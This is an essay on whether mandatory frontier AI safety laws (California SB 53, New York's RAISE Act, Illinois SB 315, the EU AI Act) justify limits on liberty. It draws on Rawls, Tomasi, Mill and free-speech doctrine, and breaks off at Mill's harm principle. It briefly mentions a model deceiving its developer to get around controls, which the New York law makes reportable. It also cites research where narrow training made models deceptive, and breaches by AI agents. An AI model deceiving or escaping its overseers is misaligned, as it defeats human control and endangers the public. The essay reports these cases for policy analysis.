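# The ethics of mandatory AI safety rules and their limits on liberty

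## What do mandatory AI safety rules require, and whose freedom do they limit?

Mandatory AI safety rules are laws that require companies that build AI to take precautions against serious accidents and misuse. Depending on the law, a company may have to publish a safety plan, report dangerous failures, admit auditors or test a model before releasing it. Most rules apply to frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models. Though the rules are recent, they raise an old question in political philosophy about when the state may force people to act, or stop them from acting, to keep others safe.

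A law might forbid a company to sell access to a newly trained model until someone has tested whether it can help an amateur make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network. The company has harmed nobody, and perhaps its model never would, but its engineers and waiting customers have lost an option. If the model did turn out to be dangerous, the harm would fall on other people, most of whom have never heard of it. One can defend the law as protecting those people's freedom, or as a loss of freedom that safety makes worthwhile. Either defence might support the same statute, but they require different evidence and set different limits on what the state may do next.

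### From promises to statutes

American policy began with voluntary safety commitments, which the Biden administration secured from seven AI companies in July 2023. That October, an executive order required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any model had then used, to tell the government about the training, the security around the model and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities (Anderljung and Korinek, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states began passing their own laws. California passed the first American statute on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final form of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which closely follows the Californian text, in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).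 Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act in 2024, with a chapter on general-purpose models.

| Law | Applies from | Computing power that brings a model under it | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for models with "systemic risk") | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
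| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; some duties from January 2028 | 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | Yearly, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The three state laws share a design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, traces it to a dilemma in which legislatures may entrench useless rules if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking it.

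### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the RAISE Act its final form, requires every "large frontier developer" (one with yearly revenue above $500 million) to write a safety framework, post it online and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does in that case, and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, from theft. The law sets no risk thresholds of its own, so a company that keeps to lax ones probably complies, even though it would face a fine for setting strict ones and missing them. The law therefore requires these companies to be open and consistent, and only indirectly to be cautious. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold must provide a much shorter report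 on each new model, and the main penalty clause does not apply to them.

California's duties are similar: the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

**Incident reporting.** Companies must tell an authority about events they might prefer to keep quiet. New York's list includes theft of model weights that leads to injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes injury. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must also report that a model deceived it to get around its controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has 72 hours to report, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger. Californian companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to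 the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil fine. The public learns less than officials do, because New York exempts the reports from its freedom-of-information law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2028.

An independent audit requires a company to let outsiders examine its documents. Illinois is the first American state to require one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York considered the idea and dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor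 sees unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. A redacted report is then published online. The auditor checks compliance with the law, which largely means compliance with the company's own framework. The auditor does not have to certify that a model is safe, and a bad report does not stop a release.

**Pre-deployment testing.** The state laws address testing indirectly, through disclosure. A large developer in New York must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model, but it needs nobody's approval. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act directly requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A provider that refuses risks a fine of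 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The provider still runs the tests and ordinarily decides when to launch, so neither the US nor Europe has enacted the full requirement in the opening example, under which a developer must wait for a regulator's verdict before release.

**Compute licensing.** Under a licensing regime, training or releasing a model is unlawful until an official permits it. Anderljung and Korinek proposed such a regime for deployment and possibly for development. For the riskiest systems they wanted a "safety case", in which the company has to show a regulator that its model poses no unacceptable risk, much as an aircraft maker does before a new type flies. No law in the table goes this far. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that even the less demanding federal FRONTIER Act was still under revision at the start of December.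 New York and Illinois have a clause that resembles a licence but works as a register. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement consists mostly of names, addresses and owners, and neither text gives officials a ground for refusing a complete one. The fine for ignoring the requirement is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, which a company with half a billion dollars in revenue could easily pay.

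**Power to block a release.** This power lets an official stop a particular model. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that refuses. The United States has no law written for this purpose, but its government stopped two models by other means in June 2026.

The existing outright bans apply to particular uses of AI. Article 5 of the AI Act, for instance, forbids certain kinds of social scoring, regardless of who builds the system or how well it performs in tests. None of the four laws prohibits training a model above a given size.

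### Is the federal testing compulsory?

On paper, the US federal framework for early government access to AI models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered". Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

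Many readers doubted that a company could decline to take part. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the scheme effectively a licensing requirement. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom he quotes, objected that if the threshold is classified, researchers will not know whether the model they are training is covered. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that a company that stays out invites national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Neil Chilson, another analyst Mowshowitz cites, viewed the order more favorably. He thought it was right to reject licensing and that the 30-day cap made the process more predictable, but he noted that officials face no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

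The doubters gained some support ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, including staff based outside the United States, and Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the controls the first major use of export-control law against AI models themselves rather than chips. Their legal basis was separate from Order 14409, which leaves departments' existing powers unchanged. The testing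 is therefore voluntary in law, but a company deciding whether to volunteer knows that the same government can take its product off the market. The company also cannot easily find out what the testing involves. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August officials reviewed the framework with the companies but kept it from the public.

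The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, is more plainly voluntary. It followed a summer of security breaches by AI agents. The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it specifies no common auditor or testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the signatories' only mention of compulsion, that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Illinois's statute also calls for an outside auditor, but it adds compulsion by letting the attorney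 general sue a company that hires none.

### Whose freedom?

The rules restrict companies first. But a corporation's freedom hardly matters for its own sake, and philosophers who object to the rules are usually thinking of the people behind the company, such as owners who want to use their property and engineers who want to build. The rules also burden some companies more than others. Anderljung and Korinek concede that costly rules may concentrate the market among companies that can afford them, and they suggest subsidies and antitrust enforcement to address this.

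The rules restrict some researchers more than others. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, and the EU exempts models that serve only scientific research and development. Scientists at frontier companies have no such exemption, and in June a foreign scientist at one could lose access to her own employer's model. But some rules give employees more freedom to speak by limiting what companies can put in their contracts. Illinois, for example, forbids developers to silence or punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

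Users lose access when a model is delayed or restricted. When Anthropic shut down two models, its customers had broken no law and had no part in the proceedings. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing on X that testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

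The last group is the people exposed to the risk. The New York and Illinois laws define a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. The potential victims need not have signed any terms of service, and they cannot opt out of the risk. They may also benefit from AI. The same person may use a model at work, hope that it speeds up a cure for her illness, and live near a hospital that a cyberattack could disable. Counting her only as a potential victim, or only as a customer, assumes an answer to whether the rules are justified.

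### What it means to limit a freedom

Philosophers use "freedom" to mean several different things, and a rule can reduce one without affecting another. *Negative liberty*, the term that Isaiah Berlin made standard in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, is the absence of interference by others with what a person could otherwise do. Every instrument above reduces the company's negative liberty, since even a duty to publish a document removes the option of saying nothing. An attacker who uses a model to shut down a hospital also interferes with people, so a rule that prevents such attacks can also protect negative liberty.

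Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) centers on *domination*, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. In the standard example, a slave with a kindly master may go years without interference but is still unfree. For AI rules, the idea shifts attention from how often officials stop a model to whether anything constrains them when they do. It applies equally to a company whose decisions could endanger millions of people who have no say in them.

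A *basic liberty* is a freedom, such as conscience, speech or personal security, that a theory of justice does not allow to be traded for ordinary social or economic gains. The best-known version of the idea is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Whether releasing an AI model is a basic liberty affects which reasons can justify restricting it. If it were one, cheaper electricity or faster growth would not be enough. If it is an ordinary commercial freedom, a legislature may restrict it for the same sorts of reasons that it restricts the sale of fireworks.

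Most liberal writers start from a presumption in favour of liberty, which means that whoever restricts freedom must justify doing so, while the person who wants to act need not first explain why. John Stuart Mill put the burden of proof there in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), and Joel Feinberg opened his study of the criminal law, *Harm to Others* (1984), from the same position. When the arguments for and against a restriction are evenly matched, the presumption leaves people free. It does not settle how strong a justification must be, and some philosophers think it is too broad. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), denied that there is any general right to liberty. In his view, a city that makes a street one-way limits what drivers may do, but needs only an ordinary reason of public convenience.

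The safety case requires a company to prove its model safe before it may proceed. This is compatible with the presumption because the legislature and the company have separate burdens. The legislature owes citizens a justification for having the regime at all. Once it has given a good one, it can consistently require each company to supply the proof in its own case, as it does with new medicines. A harder problem is that the people exposed to the risk can invoke the presumption too. If releasing a dangerous model would itself interfere with their lives, they may ask the developer to justify the release.

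### Two ways of defending the rules

The *protective justification* holds that a safety rule secures people's liberties against a greater threat. Someone killed by an engineered pathogen loses every freedom, and someone whose bank, hospital and water supply fail together loses many. Personal security appears on most lists of basic liberties, so a law that guards it against frontier models resembles the law of assault, which limits one person's freedom to protect another's. On this view, the company in the opening example cannot complain that the state has put comfort above liberty, because the test exists to protect liberty. The argument succeeds only if the threat is real, the rule reduces it, and the freedom the rule secures outweighs or takes precedence over the freedom it removes. It fits the fifty deaths or injuries in New York's definition well, but the alternative trigger, a billion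 dollars of property damage, is harder to describe as a threat to anyone's basic liberty.

Under the *trade-off justification*, the rule takes freedom away, but another good, usually safety, outweighs the loss. Its defenders think this is the more honest account. The customers whom Anthropic cut off in June were less free for those weeks, and telling them that they had really gained liberty would be a poor answer, even if the decision was right. The legislative findings in New York's act also seem to fit this account, since they cite public safety, trust, accountability and competition but never liberty. A legislature that reasons this way must keep the loss of freedom in view, so it always has a reason to look for a less restrictive rule that would be as effective. It must also explain how to weigh two unlike goods against each other, and why, if safety can justify a small loss of liberty,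 it could not also justify a much larger one.

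## Is building or using powerful AI a basic liberty?

The reasons a legislature needs for a law depend on which freedom the law limits. If training or releasing a powerful model were a basic liberty, Rawls's priority rule would allow limits on it only for the sake of other basic liberties, so the trust, accountability and competition that New York's legislature cited would not justify them. If it is an ordinary freedom, those reasons can count, and supporters of a rule need not show that the rule protects anyone's liberty.

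Building and using AI cover very different activities, so there is unlikely to be a single answer to whether they are basic liberties. One person asks a model on her own laptop to criticise her sermon, a doctoral student trains a small network to see how it learns, and a company uses a whole data centre for months to train its next product. All three may appeal to freedom, but they are exercising different freedoms.

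### Rawls's short list

Rawls's *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981) is a lecture written partly in reply to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It lists as basic liberties freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. The list does not include liberty in general. Rawls agreed that the state needs a sufficient reason to restrict any conduct, but he denied that this presumption gives priority to any particular freedom.

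Rawls decided which liberties belong on the list by asking which ones citizens need to develop and exercise two "moral powers" over a whole life. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes a life worthwhile. Freedom of thought easily qualifies, because citizens must be free to argue about politics to properly exercise their sense of justice, and free to read about other religions to properly revise their views of a good life.

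Rawls deliberately kept his list of basic liberties short because they sometimes conflict, and each addition creates more conflicts, until legislators are back to the open-ended balancing that the list was meant to prevent. Even for the listed liberties, he protected only a "central range of application" and let the state regulate the rest. He distinguished regulating speech, such as by requiring speakers at a meeting to take turns, from restricting it, such as by banning the defense of a religious doctrine.

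Rawls applied this test strictly to ownership. He counted personal property as a basic liberty because people need some secure possessions for independence and self-respect. He excluded the right to own means of production and natural resources, along with its socialist counterpart, an equal right to share in controlling them. He could not see how either was necessary to the moral powers, so he left the matter to later stages of lawmaking, when people know their society's circumstances and traditions. A data centre full of AI chips is a means of production, just as a steel mill is. A Rawlsian state may let private companies own one as a matter of economic policy, but not as a basic liberty.

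Rawls left full freedom of contract off his list of basic liberties for similar reasons. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with agreements between bakers and their employers. Rawls considered the decision a mistake because he thought the results of economic competition were acceptable only where background conditions are just. He also left out product advertising, even though it is a kind of speech. The law may punish false advertisements and require sellers to label the dangers of their goods. New York's requirement to publish a summary of a model's risk assessment is much closer to a warning label than to interference with belief.

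Rawls also held that people cannot give up a basic liberty by agreement, so no court should enforce a promise never to change one's religion. AI companies commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing model. A customer who agreed to this would have trouble persuading anyone that the clause was void because it violated a basic liberty.

### Tomasi's case for a longer list

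In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), John Tomasi keeps Rawls's test but argues that Rawls misapplied it. He would add to the basic liberties private ownership of productive property and the right to decide many of the terms on which one works. One of his examples is Amy, who runs a dog-washing business called Pup-in-the-Tub and finds that work central to her life.

In *Can Economic Liberties Be Basic Liberties?*, an essay for the site Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Samuel Freeman, a follower of Rawls, objected that a basic liberty must be necessary to the moral powers of all citizens. Amy may need a business, but most people direct their own lives without one. Many workers in northern Europe could equally say that the right to strike is essential to their plans, and that does not make it a basic liberty either. Freeman also thought the proposal would rule out acceptable laws and policies. Laws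 against price-fixing and the compulsory purchase of land for a railway limit economic freedom for the sake of efficiency or the public good, and nobody may limit a basic liberty for those reasons. He did not consider economic rights trivial, and he thought a constitution could guarantee them while still letting special public reasons override them.

In *Reply to Samuel Freeman*, Tomasi accepted that a basic liberty must matter to all citizens and argued that the economic liberties he adds do. People who find election campaigns annoying still need political liberty, he argued, and an assembly-line worker and a member of a cooperative both have an interest in choosing what form of ownership to take part in, even if neither wants to own a business as Amy does. He also charged the Rawlsians with inconsistency. They would reject a religious liberty that let people choose a faith but let the state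 decide how many days a week they could worship, yet they treat the bare right to choose an occupation as enough liberty in work.

The charge has some force, because choosing to be an AI researcher would mean little if the state could forbid every project worth doing. But Tomasi conceded that his argument gives nobody a right to completely unregulated activity. He answered Freeman's point about price-fixing by saying that collusion fails to respect other citizens as authors of their own lives. A developer who exposes people to a serious risk of death without testing for it seems to show the same lack of respect, in a more serious form.

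Alan Patten's *Are The Economic Liberties Basic?* (2014) argues that Tomasi's claim, depending on how he formulates it, is either compatible with ordinary Rawlsian liberalism or in conflict with even minimal taxation. A similar dilemma arises for AI. A right to do business under reasonable safety rules is compatible with all four statutes now in force or about to take effect, while a right strong enough to rule out those statutes would probably also rule out drug approval and building codes. Tomasi's view would still matter for rules with purposes other than safety. If he is right, a cap on model size to protect jobs, or a licence that mostly shields established firms from competitors, would need a much stronger justification than Rawls would require.

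None of this gives much support to treating frontier training itself as a basic liberty, since only a few companies can afford it. The case for protecting use is stronger, because almost everyone may come to depend on AI. If people learn, write and follow politics with its help, as they now do with the internet, losing access could impair both of a person's moral powers. But Freeman pointed out that people also need education and health care to exercise those powers, and Rawls did not make them basic liberties. Moreover, people would need access to some capable model, but seldom to a particular one on the day its developer wants to launch it.

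### Does freedom of research cover dangerous experiments?

Defenders of frontier development can avoid the argument about property by appealing to scientific freedom. Rawls's list of basic liberties includes freedom of thought, and training a large model is partly an experiment, since even its developers cannot predict in detail what it will be able to do.

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt observed in *Scientific freedom* (2010) that people who invoke the freedom of research seldom give a reason for it, and he reconstructed two arguments. The epistemological argument is that science is a collective effort that people can organise efficiently only if researchers are free. The usual reasoning is that no central authority knows which approach will succeed, so different groups should try different ones. The political argument is that citizens rely on scientific knowledge to form their political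 preferences, so scientists must produce it independently of the major political powers.

The epistemological argument is a good reason for the state not to choose scientists' hypotheses for them. But it is based on the efficiency of free research, and a freedom that people value for its efficiency can be restricted when exercising it does too much harm. So the argument cannot make research a basic liberty in Rawls's sense. The political argument comes closer, because it connects research to the sense of justice. It strongly supports letting independent scientists study what AI models can do, whom they harm and how well companies control them. It supports a company training a model in secret much less, since citizens learn nothing from results the company keeps to itself. If the largest AI companies are themselves political powers, Wilholt's political argument may even support making them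 disclose more.

Both arguments also leave open which part of research they protect. Holding a hypothesis, publishing a result and running an experiment are separate acts that put other people at risk in different ways. The philosopher Stefan Gosepath, writing for Freie Universität Berlin in 2025, argued that research can hardly discover significant truths unless it is free from outside influence, but he accepted that it must really aim at the truth and that this aim does not justify every means. A doctor may believe that a drug works and publish her reasons, but she may not give it to patients without their consent. By the same reasoning, anyone may hold and publish a theory about how larger models behave, even if a regulator may stop a particular training run.

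Limits on AI experiments are hard to separate fully from limits on knowledge, because some questions about very large models may be unanswerable until someone trains one. If a ban prevents people from learning the answers, a legislature should count that as a real loss. But some medical questions could also be answered only through unethical experiments, and few people conclude that doctors have a right to perform those experiments.

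Publication can also be dangerous. In 2011, two university teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, experimented with H5N1 bird flu. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, describe how a federal advisory board first asked for a halt to publication and the removal of methodological details, for fear that someone would use them to start a pandemic, then reversed its decision six months later. The experiments were already over when the board objected, so its advice could affect the risk that readers would copy them, but not the risk of a laboratory accident. Likewise, a rule meant to stop an AI model from escaping its developer's control during training has to cover training, while a rule about release may be enough if the worry is misuse by outsiders.

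Scientists sometimes reply that how knowledge is used is other people's responsibility. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view scientific isolationism and asks whether it can be justified. One possible defence is that scientists should find things out while others decide what society does with the results. But that arrangement works only if someone assesses the likely uses, so it is a weak objection to a regulator who proposes to assess them.

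### Is code speech?

In the United States, opponents of AI rules can also appeal to freedom of speech. But the First Amendment can protect less or more than a just society must protect. It covers only the speech of humans within American jurisdiction, as the law professor Peter Salib notes in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, yet a researcher in Nairobi has the same moral claim to speak as one in Boston. American courts also protect much of the product advertising that Rawls left off his list of basic liberties.

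The leading case on code concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project. Federal law treated encryption software as a weapon, so Bernstein needed a licence to export it, and he argued that this kept him from teaching his work or publishing it online. The trial court agreed that the code was speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a federal appeals court also ruled in his favour, but did not extend the protection to object code, the version machines run. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, stress that the decision does not bind later courts and that Bernstein won because he had used his code to communicate with other researchers. Other appeals courts have since held that source code has both expressive and functional elements, and that the government may take its function into account.

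Applying these cases to AI, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not model weights. People don't communicate ideas to each other through trillions of numbers that none of them can read. One objection is that a language model, unlike other machines, has the function of producing language, so its expressive part is hard to separate from the rest. Researchers also study published weights to learn how models work, so a ban on publishing them would impede some inquiry. But publishing weights, unlike publishing a paper, gives anyone who downloads them a working system, with whatever dangerous abilities it contains, and the developer cannot take it back. The moral claim to publish weights is therefore weaker than the claim to explain in print how one made them, even if a court decides that both are speech.

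American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, which means stopping speech before it happens. To ban a publication outright, the government must show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That phrase comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret Defense Department study. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing supposed instructions for building a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material, so the Supreme Court never reviewed the order. Mark and Scher expect that a law classifying AI research as secret would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. In 2025 they doubted that the evidence was strong enough, because nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential. The breaches by AI agents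 in the summer of 2026 have added some evidence, but breaking into a computer system does far less damage than a hydrogen bomb.

Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint. Courts may accept it if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, judges can review their decisions, and the government has to justify a refusal. The last condition conflicts with the safety case that Anderljung and Korinek proposed, in which the company has to prove its model acceptable. If releasing a model counted as protected speech, a licensing law might have to shift the burden of proof to the government.

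The law could avoid these conditions if a court found it "content-neutral", meaning that it does not single out particular messages or topics. Mark and Scher think many safety tests might qualify, but a test for whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon looks like a rule about content. Such a rule would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher believe the rule could survive, and they cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let the government bar an advocacy group from training two designated terrorist organisations in resolving conflicts, without proof that either was about to attack the United States.

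### Whose speech is a model's answer?

Salib thinks most of this difficulty rests on an error, because no protected speaker is communicating when a model answers a question. The model has no constitutional rights. Its creators did not design it to convey any particular message, and it will discuss subjects they know nothing about. Salib compares its answers to a child's remarks, which are not her parents' speech. The answer doesn't express the user's thoughts either, because she asked for something she had not already thought of. The Constitution still gives some protection to listening and to tools for speaking, but courts apply less demanding tests there. A rule that burdens listeners needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest.

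He was arguing against a growing number of scholars who think these outputs are protected speech but disagree about whose speech it is. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute it to the programmers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson attribute it to the model's creators in many common cases, while Cass Sunstein attributes it to the users. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argue that existing law does not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI. Lawrence Lessig expects ordinary doctrine to protect the outputs and sees this as a reason to change the doctrine.

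Mark and Scher reject Salib's conclusion about users. They argue that someone who writes a pamphlet with a model intends to say something, and that her speech stays protected even though the tool is unpredictable. That seems right for the pamphlet but is less convincing for an AI agent that spends a night browsing and sending messages its owner never sees. How much of the agent's speech is the owner's probably depends on how much she directs the agent and whether she adopts the result as her own.

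The moral question can be answered without deciding whose speech a model's output is. People have an interest in reading, thinking and writing with these tools, and that interest is close to the centre of freedom of thought. A law that made developers train their models to praise the government would violate it even if the output were legally nobody's speech. This is a reason for caution about Salib's gentler tests, which might permit too many restrictions if courts applied them leniently. A rule against helping people make nerve agents does not restrict the central range of free thought.

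A harder objection is that compulsory safety tests could change how a model behaves in areas they don't cover. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. They add that standard training gives models political leanings, which safety training can make worse. Even a narrow compulsory test could lead a company to change what its model says about politics, although no official asked it to. Testing can still be justified, but this risk is a reason to prefer tests for specific dangerous abilities over a vague duty to make models safe.

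### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) gives computing the legal status of a fundamental right, based on the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution. Its operative section, Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), allows the government to restrict people's private ownership or use of computing tools "for lawful purposes" only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test resembles the strict scrutiny that courts apply to rules about the content of speech.

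Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines the terms broadly. Computational resources include hardware, algorithms and machine learning, and government actions include any "test" or "permit" that restricts their ordinary use. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Courts usually consider how important an aim is before asking whether a less restrictive rule would achieve it, but Montana's definition combines the two questions. The statute's examples are ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure has a risk policy, acting against fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centres. They do not include preventing a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, but the list is open-ended, and it is hard to imagine a court rejecting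 the prevention of mass death as a compelling interest. A state that wanted to require tests or permits would have more trouble showing that they were "demonstrably necessary", since it would have to act before anyone had been hurt.

If a purpose stops being "lawful" as soon as the state forbids it, the right in the Act cannot limit any ban. A court would more likely ask whether the purpose is lawful apart from the rule in dispute. On that reading, someone who uses a computer to design a nerve agent has no claim, but a company that trains a model to sell as an office assistant does, because its own purpose is lawful even if strangers could later misuse the model. The Act therefore protects developers who mean no harm but create a risk, and these are the developers that safety rules are meant to govern.

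Its practical effect is limited, though. It binds only state and local government and explicitly leaves federal law unchanged, so it would not have helped anyone who lost access to Anthropic's models in June. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature could amend. The preamble mentions property and expression, but begins with economic growth, national security and a competitive edge over adversaries. A right justified by economic growth could also be overridden for the sake of growth, so it is very different from a basic liberty.

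New Hampshire and Idaho considered similar measures in 2025. Lee and Castro, who support this kind of law in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, report that New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment, CACR 6, would guarantee access to computational tools without listing any exceptions. If the legislature approved it, voters would decide in November 2026. Idaho's SB 1067 would stop state and local governments from disrupting the development or use of AI, and it describes computation as a form of personal expression. The bill was referred to a committee in February 2025 and had not moved by September. Montana's final text does not require human operators to be able to take over AI-controlled infrastructure, although Lee and Castro write that it does. The Montana Legislature struck a requirement for "shutdown capabilities" from the bill's title and replaced it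 with a risk management policy.

### Can a company hold a basic liberty?

Montana's Act refers to "citizens' fundamental rights", but companies own most of the computing power that frontier rules cover. On Rawls's account, a company cannot hold a basic liberty in its own right and can only claim one on behalf of persons. Basic liberties protect the two moral powers, and a company has neither a sense of justice nor a view of what makes its life worth living.

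American law starts from a similar point. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court protected political spending by corporations, reasoning that corporations are associations of citizens. Salib infers that a corporation's speech rights derive from people's rights, so they extend only as far as needed to keep people from losing protection when they speak through a company. If a model's outputs are no person's speech, a company's ownership of the model cannot make them protected speech.

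Even a derivative claim may have to yield to other people's liberties. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that barred corporations from spending money to influence most referendums. Rawls sympathised with the dissenting justices, who thought the state could prevent corporations from dominating political discussion. He thought the fair value of everyone's political liberties was at stake, and that a company's wealth did not entitle it to a greater say.

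It is therefore useful to ask who would lose what if the state restricted the company. A publisher has a strong derivative claim, because censoring it silences authors and deprives readers. An AI company can make a similar claim on behalf of its customers. That claim would be strong against a law that shut down every capable model, but it is weaker when a regulator delays one model and customers can use another. The only liberty the company can claim for its shareholders is the ownership of productive assets, which Rawls did not count as basic. Its engineers have a basic liberty to choose their occupation and say what they believe. But a company does not always represent its staff reliably, which is why Illinois protects employees who report dangers that their employer would rather not disclose.

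### Which activities have the strongest claim?

Private use of AI and the publication of ideas, criticism or research findings have the strongest claims to be basic liberties. Someone who reads, writes or works through her religious doubts with a model is exercising freedom of thought, usually at little risk to others. Small-scale research has a slightly weaker claim than these, but still a strong one, especially when independent scientists use it to inform the public about AI. The claim to publish is somewhat weaker for detailed instructions for causing harm. All these liberties have limits. Freedom of thought, for example, does not entitle anyone to be taught how to grow anthrax.

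Publishing model weights and using AI in ordinary business fall between the activities that clearly are basic liberties and those that clearly aren't. Published weights help researchers but can also spread a dangerous ability irreversibly. A small business that depends on AI has a serious claim to a basic liberty under Tomasi's theory, while under Rawls's its freedom to use AI is important but not basic.

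Commercial training at the largest scale has the weakest claim to being a basic liberty. Few people could ever do it, nobody needs to do it to develop a sense of justice or a conception of the good, and the company usually keeps much of what it learns secret. Expense alone doesn't weaken the claim, since cathedrals and newspapers are also expensive, but they serve worship and speech directly. The three state laws mostly apply to companies that train at this scale. Their computing threshold excludes private users and doctoral students, and their heavier duties fall only on the largest companies. An order that cuts off a model already in use is harder to justify, because it also affects people with much stronger claims than the developer.

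## When may the state restrict conduct that only might cause harm?

Even if training a large model is only an ordinary commercial freedom, the state needs a reason to restrict it. The usual reason is that someone might get hurt. But nearly every useful activity might hurt someone, so if any possibility of harm were enough, the state would have a reason to restrict almost everything.

### Mill on trade

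In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill proposed the harm principle, the best-known limit on reasons for restricting liberty. Under this principle, society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not a sufficient reason. The principle applies to the pressure of public opinion as well as the law.

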